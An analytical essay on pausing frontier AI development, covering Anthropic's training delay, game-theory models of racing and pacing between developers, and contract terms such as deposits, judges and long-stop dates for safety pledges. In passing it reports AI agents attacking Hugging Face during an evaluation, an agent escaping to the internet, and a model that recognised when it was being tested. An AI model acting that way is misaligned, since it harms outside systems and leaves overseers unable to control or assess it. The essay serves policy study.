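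Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the essay, but the rise is weak evidence of how much investors thought the six-week delay would hurt the company. They had been able to read about the delay for a month, and funds that track MSCI's indexes had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it.

### Waiting before a new model builds its successors

In the same essay, Amodei announced a smaller restriction that may matter more. After training any model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to improve future models' capabilities, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company calls this an experiment.

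The wait is meant to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei points out that developers have used AI for minor parts of this work for years, such as writing code to filter training data. He worries about the other extreme, where each model builds its successor without people intervening or understanding what is happening.

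He wants the law to impose a longer wait on every frontier developer. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified government agency could extend it substantially. During that time, a developer could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, has estimated the effects these waits would have. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the following median results.

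| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland assumes that developers keep to the wait throughout the period of rapid AI progress. He also assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which he calls generous.

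A short wait can have a large effect because it recurs with each new model. A developer that finished a new frontier model every ten weeks would spend a fifth of its time doing capability research without its newest model. It could still use the previous one, so progress would slow by less than a fifth.

Anthropic's version leaves several things for the company to decide. If it improves a model in 20 small steps, it must choose which one advances the frontier and starts the clock. It must also decide which research counts. For example, using the new model to find errors in training data might make the next model both safer and more capable. To check these decisions, an outside evaluator would need a record of which jobs had used the model.

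### Is six weeks long?

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race. But Lifland calculates that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of the six weeks, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Amodei is talking about how much of its lead a company might lose with its next model, whereas Lifland is estimating when anyone's AI becomes dangerous. While pretraining waits, Anthropic's researchers can keep improving existing models and looking for better training methods. A run that starts in January also benefits from what they have learned since November, so it may produce a more capable model than a run started in November would have.

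Lifland's estimate is the more useful one for judging how much time the delay gives the rest of the world, but it matters less for judging Anthropic's own security. If engineers need six weeks to protect the next model's weights, delaying the model by six weeks gives them that time, even if dangerous AI arrives somewhere in the world only two days later than it otherwise would have.

The amount of progress given up in each week of a pause is also changing. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week stop to all progress would give up as much as a 12-week stop would have the year before. Safety researchers would also fall behind twice as quickly once work resumed, unless AI made them faster too.

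The AI Futures Project wants far more time. Lifland doesn't think researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align AI much smarter than people, even with AI helping them. He believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. His group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable because he fears authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and thinks developers can build it safely. If Lifland is right about the science, no delay that one company can sustain will be long enough, whatever its terms.

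### Could anyone outside tell?

Anthropic had not published its November start date before it changed the plan, and it does not have to announce the day training begins. One commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing", suggesting that Anthropic had perhaps just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next few weeks refining them anyway. The timing is at least consistent with that, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in early November.

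Another commenter replied that an insider would probably expose a fake pause, because Amodei had made the claim so publicly. That is a fair argument against an outright lie, since many people would know if training had secretly begun, and a company that relies on its reputation for safety would risk a lot for six weeks' progress. But an employee who could confirm that no training had started might still not know whether it would have started in November if nobody had cared about safety. Schedules for large training runs often change, and even the people in charge may disagree about why.

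The staff transfers are stronger evidence of a real sacrifice, as a third commenter argued. A gap between training runs would happen anyway, but moving more than 100 technical people off their usual work slows that work in any month. The evidence would be stronger still if outsiders could confirm where those people were working in the spring.

### A fixed date or a release condition

The terms of a pause matter most when the safety work runs late. Suppose a security team expects to finish its protections in six weeks but needs ten. If the developer has fixed a restart date, training begins after six weeks and runs for four without the full protections, so the training teams lose no time to the delay. If the developer has instead promised to wait until the protections work, training starts after ten weeks, so managers have the same reason to staff the security team properly as they had under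 Anthropic's old promise to pause.

A release condition allows for delays in the safety work only if the standard stays the same. After six weeks, the company has researchers and expensive chips ready for the training run, and it can start on time by deciding that three-fifths of the planned protections are enough. An outsider who never saw the original list would find it hard to tell whether the company had finished on schedule or lowered the standard.

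Anthropic has combined a minimum delay with a condition on safety progress. The six-week minimum prevents it from declaring itself ready after two weeks, and its promise to extend the delay could allow more time if the safety work runs late. But the company alone judges its progress, so starting pretraining in January could mean either that the safety work went well or that the company lowered its standard. A second postponement would be more convincing evidence that the condition constrains the company, because Anthropic would be giving up more time after its rivals had seen the first date.

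Like a fixed date, the 14-day wait ends whether or not the safety work is finished. If safety researchers need 20 days to understand a new model, the model can start helping to build its successor six days before they finish. Amodei's proposed law would let an agency lengthen the wait in such a case, but under the voluntary version only Anthropic can, and it would be extending a restriction on itself.

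## When rivals keep going: a model of joint pausing

The pauses of 2026 each slowed one company while its rivals carried on. In January, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, had said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was very hard to get an enforceable agreement in which "they slow down and we slow down". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) quote this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and ask why such coordination is difficult. The two economists returned to the question that September in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which works out when two companies that care only about profit would keep to a safe pace without a government making them.

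Both firms are givers. Each gives up speed only as long as the other does, so they trade in small, continuous instalments. There is no funder, because safety research advances by itself at a fixed rate. The main threat to the bargain is a rival that speeds up, whereas the earlier sections dealt mostly with a single organisation breaking its own promise.

### Speed, safety and risk

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Its capability, A, is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, X, represents the state of alignment research or society's preparedness. X rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, so a racing firm's capability always rises faster than X. The key variable is D, the capability of the more advanced firm minus X.

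There is no risk while D is zero or less. When D is above zero, a disaster occurs at a hazard rate λ(D), which stays the same or rises as D grows. A hazard rate of 0.05 a year means roughly a 5 per cent chance of disaster over the next year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, whichever firm caused it. Pausing doesn't remove the risk at once, because existing models remain dangerous until safety catches up.

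Firm 1 earns profit at the rate e^(αA₁ − βA₂), and firm 2's formula swaps A₁ and A₂. Each firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profit at a rate r greater than α − β, and development costs them nothing.

Under the *racing* strategy, a firm always moves at speed 1. Under the *pacing* strategy, two firms that are level with each other behave as follows.

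| Position of the two firms | Speed of each |
|---|---|
| Behind safety (D < 0) | 1 |
| Exactly level with safety (D = 0) | g |
| Slightly ahead of safety (0 < D ≤ a cutoff) | 0, until safety catches up |
| Further ahead than the cutoff | 1 |

If one firm is behind the other, it races to catch up. The leader then does whatever benefits it most, which may mean slowing at once, racing for a while and then waiting, or never waiting.

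### When racing lasts and when pacing lasts

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither firm can do better by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh find that the possible equilibria depend on the *effective hazard*. This is the constant hazard that would give a joint race that starts with capability level with safety the same value as it has under the actual risks. If the hazard is the same everywhere above the safety line, the effective hazard equals that hazard.

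| Effective hazard | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent joint pacing |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing everywhere |

At a low hazard, a firm can always do better by abandoning the pause. Suppose both firms are keeping level with safety and one starts racing forever. Nobody can overtake it, so it faces the same risk as in a joint race. Its rival will be no more advanced than in a joint race, so the racing firm earns at least as much as it would in one. If a joint race is worth more than joint pacing, no threat can deter the firm, because the worst its rival can do is race too.

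In the middle range, both firms would rather pace together, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the leader keeps level with safety until the rival draws even, and then races, its payoff is 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races immediately. Slowing down gives the leader a short period without risk but loses it the lead. If the rival were willing to pace once the two were level, the same slowdown would lead to permanent safety. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

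When the hazard is high, slowing down is worthwhile even if a rival never does. A leader whose capability is level with safety benefits from pacing for a while, because its rival creates no risk until the rival catches up. It is then no longer an equilibrium for every firm to race. But firms whose capability starts far enough ahead of safety will still race, because they would lose too much by waiting.

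Firms can also respond to their rivals' past actions. With a *grim trigger*, both pace until either one departs from the agreed speed, then both race forever. If the hazard never exceeds (1 − g)α, this strategy sustains permanent pacing exactly when each firm values pacing at least as much as racing. The threat is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. The model has no false alarms, but two real companies that relied on this strategy could start an endless race over one.

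Cooperation between the firms can also be unsafe for everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with a constant hazard in the middle range, both firms can sometimes earn more by taking turns, with one racing while the other waits, than by pacing. This works when a firm's own progress raises its profit fast enough (α greater than r plus the hazard). Both firms keep to this arrangement, so the risk of disaster continues.

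### An example of slow safety progress

Take a constant hazard of 0.05 a year whenever the frontier is ahead of safety, with α − β = 0.10 and r = 0.15. Two firms that start level with safety and pace together each earn, per unit of their current yearly profit,

1/(r − g(α − β)).

If they race together, each earns

1/(r − (α − β) + 0.05) = 10.

Pacing is worth 11.1 when g is 0.6, so the firms do better by holding back, but it is worth only 8.3 when g is 0.3. Holding back and pressing ahead are worth the same when g is 0.5.

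At the slower rate of safety progress, both firms prefer a race that must eventually end in disaster and has a 39 per cent chance of doing so within ten years. Racing increases their profits by 10 per cent a year until the disaster, compared with only 3 per cent a year for pacing. A safety programme that runs at half its expected speed can therefore remove the case for restraint, even though the danger of racing has not changed.

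This calculation compares joint payoffs and is not the full equilibrium condition. It shows whether permanent pacing can last, but whether racing can also last depends only on α. The next table assumes α = 0.20 and β = 0.10.

| Safety speed g | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Hazards at which either can last | Result at a hazard of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.3 | 10 | 0.07 to 0.14 | Only racing |
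| 0.6 | 11.1 | 10 | 0.04 to 0.08 | Either |
| 0.8 | 14.3 | 10 | 0.02 to 0.04 | Only pacing |

At g = 0.6, both firms would gain 11 per cent by pacing, but they might still race. If α were 0.12 and β were 0.02, the joint payoffs would be the same, but racing would no longer be an equilibrium because a firm would lose less when its rival caught up.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and more patient firms generally favour pacing, or at least do not hurt it. Patience matters only if the hazard rises with distance from safety, because the worst risks then come late in a race. Racing can persist even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance, because the race then takes the firms into danger only slowly.

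### How long rivals will wait for safety to catch up

The firms in the example start level with safety, but AI developers may already be ahead of it. They would then have to stop completely and wait, still exposed to the hazard and with no growth in profit. If the wait lasts T years and g is 0.6, it is worth

5(1 − e^(−0.2T)) + 11.1e^(−0.2T).

A firm would earn 5 if it stayed paused and exposed forever, and pacing is worth 11.1 once safety arrives. Racing is worth 10, so waiting is better only if the wait, T, is less than about one year. The firms will wait up to 3.1 years if safety advances at 0.8, but only six months if it advances at 0.55.

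In this model, slow safety work lengthens the wait and also makes pacing less valuable once the wait is over. Firms at g = 0.6 might wait 15 months if the wait came as a series of short delays, even though they would have raced if they had known its full length at the start.

### Progress that a rival cannot see

So far each firm could always see the other's capability, but real developers use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay with a lag, L. A new model becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates risk only after L has passed.

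A firm can now race in secret for a period L before its rival finds out. By then it has a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival starts racing at once. A longer lag makes this lead bigger and the temptation to cheat stronger. Below the lower hazard cutoff, permanent pacing fails however short the lag. When the effective hazard is at or above (1 − g)α, pacing can survive any lag, because a firm does not benefit from racing ahead even if its rival never responds. Between these two levels, if the hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, pacing can survive only if the lag is no longer than some maximum.

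With the numbers in the table above, that maximum is about three years when g is 0.6, 1.2 years at 0.55 and about five months at 0.52. So firms can tolerate a lot of secrecy when safety research is moving quickly, but very little when the advantage of pacing is small. At g = 0.6, a firm that cheated for three years would afterwards earn about 13 per cent more than it would in an even race.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as those from METR, could shorten the lag. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. Rivals could learn little from METR's review of Anthropic about how fast the company expected to move, because the forecasts were redacted.

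The joint-pausing model assumes that hidden AI models are harmless, which is doubtful. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, before any release. If unreleased models are dangerous, a firm that races in secret exposes its rival to a risk the rival doesn't know about. The firm also faces the risk itself well before it profits, so cheating is less attractive than it is in the joint-pausing model.

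In their earlier paper, Fudenberg and Koh studied firms that can stop only permanently. If each learns immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster news can do harm if each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational and won't race forever. Each firm then loses little by letting the rival stop first, and an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once can disappear, returning only when news travels faster still.

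### A one-shot race in which information is dangerous

An older and better-known model leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about openness. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

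A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. The number e measures enmity between the teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases, in which teams know no team's capability (not even their own), only their own, or every team's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and e is 1.

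| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble on less safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. Teams that don't know any team's strength, including their own, can't adjust in either way. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they can lower it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that gambled. Less enmity always lowers the risk. Among five teams that don't know any team's strength, halving enmity reduces the risk from 60 to 20 per cent.

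The two models reach different conclusions about information mainly because of how often the players choose. Armstrong and colleagues' teams choose once, so they can use what they know about a rival only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms choose continuously, so they can also use it to reward restraint and punish a breach. The models also consider different kinds of information. A joint pause is easier to sustain if rivals can confirm that nobody has sped up, but may be harder if they learn that one of them is a few weeks from taking the lead. In practice, the same inspection could easily reveal both.

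### More rivals, paid-for safety and wider harm

Assuming only two firms probably makes joint pacing look easier than it is. With five, any one of them can break the pause, and each has to watch four others. More rivals don't necessarily make joint pacing impossible, since Fudenberg and Koh's result about firms that stop for good extends to more than two firms if everyone sees every stop immediately.

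Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh, he includes a commercial prize that tends to go to whichever lab arrives first. In his main example, each lab puts 11 per cent of its compute into capability research when there are two labs, 50 per cent when there are three, and 95 per cent, the model's maximum, when there are four. If each new lab adds its own risk instead of sharing a fixed total, labs may race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases he calculated.

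Gan also estimates what one lab achieves by slowing down alone. In the model, three racing labs face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one of them cuts its capability research almost to zero, the others reduce the share of compute they spend on theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. A rule that held all three to the same low level would cut it to 6 per cent. These figures illustrate the argument and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of the incentive to win so that three labs would choose 50 per cent.

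In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms also can't speed up safety research by paying for it. If they could, pacing would often be easier to sustain. In the worked example, the firms are certain to race when g is 0.3, but raising it to 0.6 would make the race avoidable. But safety research protects both firms, so each would like the other to pay, and either could promise the money and deliver it late.

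More safety work may also encourage labs to race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent of compute, the labs increase capability research from 50 to 75 per cent. The risk of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent, whereas it would fall to 4 per cent if a common rule also limited their speed. The two models disagree because Fudenberg and Koh's firms face no risk while they stay level with safety, so faster safety progress makes pacing more rewarding. Gan's labs always face some risk, and in his example better safety makes racing less dangerous, so they race more.

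A fixed g also means that a pause in the model never slows safety research. If a joint pause left safety researchers without more advanced models to study, as Anthropic fears its own pause would, safety would advance more slowly while the firms waited for it. Racing would then look better than it does in the model.

The model counts a disaster only as lost profit, which favours racing. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they took any of the harm to society into account. In the example with g = 0.3, racing is worth 10 and pacing 8.3. If a firm also counted a loss of K when disaster struck, racing would be worth 10 − 0.25K, because the hazard and the discounting together reduce the expected loss to a quarter of K. Joint pacing would then be better for any K above 6.7, so a firm would only have to value everyone else's losses in a catastrophe at about seven years of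 its own current profits.

The firms in the model also agree on how dangerous racing is, but real developers may disagree. At g = 0.6, a firm that estimates the hazard at 0.03 instead of 0.05 values racing at 12.5 and pacing at 11.1, so it would break a pause that its more worried rival wanted to keep.

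## Contract terms that decide what a delay does

Parties who give something up now in exchange for work that takes years need a written agreement to settle who bears the loss if the work is late. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't need one because they can respond to each other's moves immediately. The main cases so far have dealt with delay in very different ways.

| Case | What the giver gave up | Trigger | Judge | Release condition | Deposit or remedy | Result when the programme slipped |
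|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British Sentry, 2021 | Radar patrols | Successor due in 2023 | Defence ministry | None | None | A gap of about five years instead of two |
| British Nimrod, 2010 | Submarine-hunting patrols | Successor due in 2012 | Defence ministry | None | None | Cancellation, and a ten-year gap |
| American E-3 | Half the aircraft at its main base | Successor due in 2027 | Air Force and Congress | None for retired aircraft | A law against shrinking the fleet below 16 | New target of 2032, after an attempt to cancel |
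| New START, 2010 | Senators' power to block the treaty, then deployed weapons | Yearly budgets and finished designs | The president | Withdrawal from the treaty | A report to Congress | Full reductions, but neither promised building open by 2026 |
| Celgene, 2019 | The company | Three drug approvals by fixed dates | The FDA | None | A lawsuit over the buyer's efforts | No payment after a 36-day delay |
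| OpenAI's 20 per cent, 2023 | Chips, as it moved them | Four years, with no schedule | OpenAI | None stated | None | Far less compute than the team expected |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 | Nothing until a model crossed a threshold | A threshold crossed before safeguards were ready | Anthropic | Working safeguards | None | Withdrawal of the general promise in 2026 |
| OpenAI's September pause, 2026 | 11 days of training and tool use | An agent's escape to the internet | OpenAI | Repairs and better monitoring | None | No published date that could slip |
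| Anthropic's training delay, 2026 | At least six weeks of pretraining | January, if safety work has gone well | Anthropic | Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress | None | Not yet known |

Nobody in these cases put up a deposit. Celgene's shareholders had the most independent judge and the clearest right to sue, but a short delay cost them the whole payment because their contract paid nothing if a deadline was missed, even narrowly. The E-3 is the only case in which someone outside the service protected part of the old capability until the new one arrived. The AI developers decide for themselves when they may take back what they gave up, and they can do so more easily than the other givers.

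### Release on delivery

Under release on delivery, a sacrifice or an old arrangement lasts until the later work is done, however late that is. The American law on the E-3 partly works this way, and so did Anthropic's old promise to pause.

When the funder is separate, this puts the cost of delay on the party that can prevent it. If an old fleet costs 80 a year to run, a ministry that lets the successor arrive two years late has to find 160 it had hoped to save.

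Suppose an AI developer funds its own safety work and promises not to start its next training run until it has protected the new model's weights from theft. The security work costs 30 and should finish on the day the run was due to start. Each month the work is late holds back the run and costs the developer another 8 in lost progress and sales. Keeping the promise therefore costs 30 if the work finishes on time, 62 if it is four months late and 78 if it is six months late.

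Release on delivery fails if the developer can lower the standard, as Anthropic could at the end of its training delay. A test is harder to interpret loosely than a description. For example, the agreement could count the safeguards as ready once an outside team with an ordinary employee's access has tried for 30 days to copy the weights and failed.

It also gives no answer if the work never finishes. The longer the wait, the more the developer gains by breaking its word.

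### A deposit

Suppose the developer deposits money with a third party and forfeits the deposit if it starts the run early and drops the security work. If the developer has no reputation at stake, it will keep its promise as long as doing so costs no more than the deposit (the earlier condition, c + hk ≤ D + R, with R = 0).

| Slip | Cost of keeping the promise | With a deposit of 30 | With a deposit of 62 | With a deposit of 78 |
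|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Four months | 62 | Breaks it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| Six months | 78 | Breaks it | Breaks it | Keeps it |

A one-week delay can make a deposit of 30 too small. The deposit matches the planned cost when the developer signs, but the delay raises that cost to about 32, and the developer then does better by breaking the promise.

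Sizing the deposit for the average delay may not help. Suppose the work has a 50 per cent chance of finishing on time, a 30 per cent chance of being four months late and a 20 per cent chance of being six months late. The average delay is 2.4 months, so the deposit would be about 49. That would hold the developer to the deal only if the work finished on time, which a deposit of 30 would also do. The deposit would have to be 62 to hold the developer in four cases out of five, and 78 to hold it in all of them.

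A bigger deposit needn't be expensive, since the developer gets it back if it keeps its word. At 10 per cent interest, tying up 78 instead of 30 for a year costs an extra 4.8, less than the cost of one month's delay.

The right size for the deposit can change after the developer signs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It notes that a sum that seems very large today might seem trivial after AI has produced enormous growth. The same could happen to a company's pledge. If the cost of waiting doubles to 16 a month, a deposit of 62 covers a two-month delay instead of a four-month one. A deposit in the company's own shares would grow with the business, but the shares might collapse if the breach led to an accident.

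The agreement must also say who receives a forfeited deposit. Paying it to an independent safety fund preserves some of the investment. If the developer forfeits 62, the fund has about twice what the original work would have cost. The fund can't secure a model on someone else's computers, and the money arrives after training has begun. But it can pay for research that helps with the next model.

This choice of recipient weakens the penalty somewhat, because a company that cares about safety places some value on what the fund does with the money. If the company values each unit the fund spends at a quarter of a unit of its own, losing 62 to the fund is equivalent to losing 46.5 outright. The deposit would have to be about 83 to hold the company to its commitment through a four-month delay. The fund also gains if the company fails to meet its commitment, so it should have no say in whether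 the company has done so.

### Instalments

The developer needs a smaller deposit if it can deliver the security work in parts and regain some of its freedom with each one. Suppose the work has three parts that cost 10 each, and finishing each part lets the developer do a third of its planned training. The first part arrives on time, but the other two slip by four months. If the developer had to hold back all its training until the work was finished, keeping the promise after the first part would cost 52: 20 for the remaining work and 32 for the wait. With a third of the training already under way, the wait costs about 21 and the total is about 41.

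This assumes that a third of the training brings a third of the benefit, but the last and largest run may bring most of it. A developer may also do the easier security work first and leave the hardest part until the end, so that three stages that look equal on paper leave most of the work for the last. The parties can limit the damage by scheduling the hardest part early.

### Interim payments and the Agreed Framework

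An interim payment compensates the side that gave up capability while the main programme is unfinished. The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, included one. North Korea froze the reactors and reprocessing plant that could have supplied it with plutonium for bombs, and let international inspectors monitor the freeze. The United States agreed to arrange two new reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003. Until the first was complete, North Korea would receive heavy fuel oil to replace the energy it had given up, with deliveries rising to 500,000 tonnes a year.

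This was a conditional trade in the strict sense, with North Korea as the giver and an international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan as the funder. South Korea and Japan were to pay for most of the reactors, estimated to cost $4.6 billion, while the United States paid for most of the oil.

The reactors fell far behind schedule. The consortium didn't pour the first concrete for them until August 2002, and by then few people expected either to run before about 2008. The oil deliveries were often late too, but they did arrive, and the freeze on plutonium lasted eight years. Without the oil, North Korea would have received almost nothing in that time for the energy it had given up.

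The arrangement collapsed over uranium enrichment, a different route to the bomb. In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on enrichment. The Agreed Framework covered plutonium in detail but dealt with enrichment only by referring to an earlier declaration by the two Koreas. The consortium stopped shipping oil after November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted its small reactor early the next year. It had kept its used reactor fuel, under seal, so it could quickly take back much of what it had given up. The consortium formally abandoned the new reactors in 2006, and North Korea tested a nuclear bomb that October.

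The oil may have cost too little to make anyone hurry. American contributions to the consortium, mostly for oil, rose from about $10 million in 1995 to about $90 million in 2002. At 5 per cent interest, postponing $4.6 billion of construction saves $230 million a year, so the funders as a group could save money by sending oil and building slowly. The payments also gave North Korea a reason to accept the delay, because it received oil while putting off the full inspection of its nuclear history that was required before it could receive the main reactor parts. An interim payment can therefore keep a delayed trade alive but also make both sides more willing to leave it unfinished.

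An AI developer that funds its own safety work can't usefully compensate itself for a delay, so it needs a different kind of interim payment. It could pay outside safety researchers 3 for each month its own work is late. But if it can escape this payment by breaking its promise, the payment makes a breach more attractive, because keeping the promise through a four-month delay would cost 74 instead of 62. The developer should therefore owe the money for every late month, whether or not it has started training.

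### An independent judge

An outside judge stops the funder from moving the due date or calling half-finished work complete. But a judge needs a standard to apply, and AI companies have published very different ones. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that these differences make it hard for third parties to check whether a company has crossed a threshold or to compare what companies require of themselves.

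A common standard may be hard to write. One popular proposal would require a developer to present a *safety case*, an argument that its model won't cause harm or escape human control, and to stop until it had satisfied outside auditors. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to carry on much as before, but with the auditors' approval.

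AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on the same blog a few months earlier, is more hopeful about outside assessors in the long run. It suggests the government could eventually limit the risk each company may run, using a weighted average of several assessors' estimates. In its example, each of three companies may run a risk of about 1 per cent a month that AI irreversibly takes control. Over 18 months, the combined risk would be 42 per cent, or 66 per cent if the assessors were wrong and the real monthly figure was 2 per cent. It's hard to see how anyone could reliably tell 1 per cent from 2 per cent for an event that has never happened.

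The agreement should also say what happens if the judge can't decide. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, partly because it often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI released it anyway. A developer that may proceed when the judge is unsure has little reason to help the judge reach a clear answer. Making the developer wait gives it a reason to help, but also exposes it to the cost of a slow judge. In the worked pledge, three months of deliberation would cost the company 24 even if it had finished its security work on time. A deadline for the judge would limit that cost, provided the clock runs only while the company is supplying what the judge has asked for.

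### A long-stop date

A long-stop date sets how late an obligation can be before a fixed consequence follows. Takeover agreements commonly have one, and if regulators haven't approved the deal by then, either side may abandon it. The Agreed Framework had only a target date for its reactors, with no automatic consequence for missing it.

In the AI pledge, the parties could set a long-stop date six months after the planned finish. If the security work was still incomplete on that date, the deposit of 78 would go to the safety fund and the company could start training. Outsiders would know the date by which they would have either the safeguards or the money.

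A long-stop date can do harm before it arrives. Suppose the company learns at the outset that the work will be seven months late. It now expects to lose the deposit whatever it does. Waiting for the long-stop date would cost it another 48 and gain it nothing, so it starts training at once.

The agreement can remove that temptation by returning part of the deposit for each month the company waits. If it returns 8 a month, the company loses 78 whether it starts immediately or waits six months, because waiting six months means spending 48 and forfeiting the remaining 30 of the deposit. Returning more than 8 a month would make waiting cheaper, but it would also weaken the company's reason to finish the work instead of abandoning it near the end.

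### A rule for changing the terms

Over several years the parties will learn things that make some of the original terms foolish. A planned safeguard may turn out not to work, or a cheaper one may appear. An agreement that nobody can change may force the developer to spend 30 on something useless, but if the developer can change the terms alone, it can remove any of them just before it would have to give something up to comply.

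A notice period is one compromise. Suppose the developer must publish any weaker terms four months before they take effect. If it publishes them on the day it learns that the security work will be four months late, the work will be finished by the time they apply, so it can't start training any sooner. If the work will be six months late, the developer could start two months sooner, a gain worth 16. Stricter terms could take effect immediately.

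The company could avoid a notice requirement by giving notice every few months, just in case. To prevent this, the agreement would have to cancel any notice the company didn't use promptly and make the company wait before giving another.

A commitment is stronger if changing it requires someone else's consent, especially someone who would lose by the change. The researchers who stayed at OpenAI because of its 2023 promise would have been good people to hold that veto. Requiring consent also helps with what Patell and Guest call the type shift problem: a costly signal of good intentions can lose its value because the people in charge may leave or change their minds. A veto held by someone else can still bind a new chief executive, who isn't bound by a predecessor's sincere assurance.

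### An exception for competitors

A developer may reasonably refuse to wait while a less careful rival overtakes it. With such a rival close behind, holding back the training run might cost 20 a month instead of 8. A deposit of 62 would then cover a delay of only about seven weeks. An exception for competitors lets the company relax its promise in this situation without breaking it.

OpenAI's 2025 framework contains an exception that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a risky model. Rodriguez cites this as evidence that companies won't slow down by themselves. If several companies have the same exception, one can relax its safeguards in response to a rival's release, and the next can then cite both of them.

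It's also hard to say how close a rival has to be to trigger an exception. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and their policies implied that a larger lead was always better. An exception that applies until a country feels safely ahead would then always apply.

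The gap in months between two racing developers can understate how long the leader could pause before the other catches up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China in raw capability at about four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the Americans stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods.

When a competitor makes progress, the company loses more by waiting, but the security work doesn't cost more. A narrow exception would therefore let the company start training while requiring it to spend the 30 and finish the work by the long-stop date, with its deposit at risk until then. An outside judge would decide whether a competitor had come within an agreed distance, such as three months.

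### A safety share tied to a capability score

All these terms need a measurable trigger. One possibility is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. A developer could promise to devote 25 per cent of its compute to safety by the time its best model reaches a set score. The AI Futures Project recommends both the percentage and an index of this kind, but it doesn't tie the percentage to a score. It would use the index to check whether limits on compute are working and to adjust them.

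If capability advances at an unexpected speed, it is better to tie safety spending to a capability score than to a date. The spending then falls due sooner if progress accelerates, and the company has another year to prepare if the next model is a year late. But a large safety programme takes time to build, so it would be wise to require smaller shares at lower scores.

Small disagreements about a score can move the due date considerably. If the index rose by 15 points a year, a two-point difference would shift it by about seven weeks. Epoch may also revise its method as old tests become too easy, so an agreement would have to specify which version counts. According to thezvi, Epoch's own reviews also found severe issues in some common tests.

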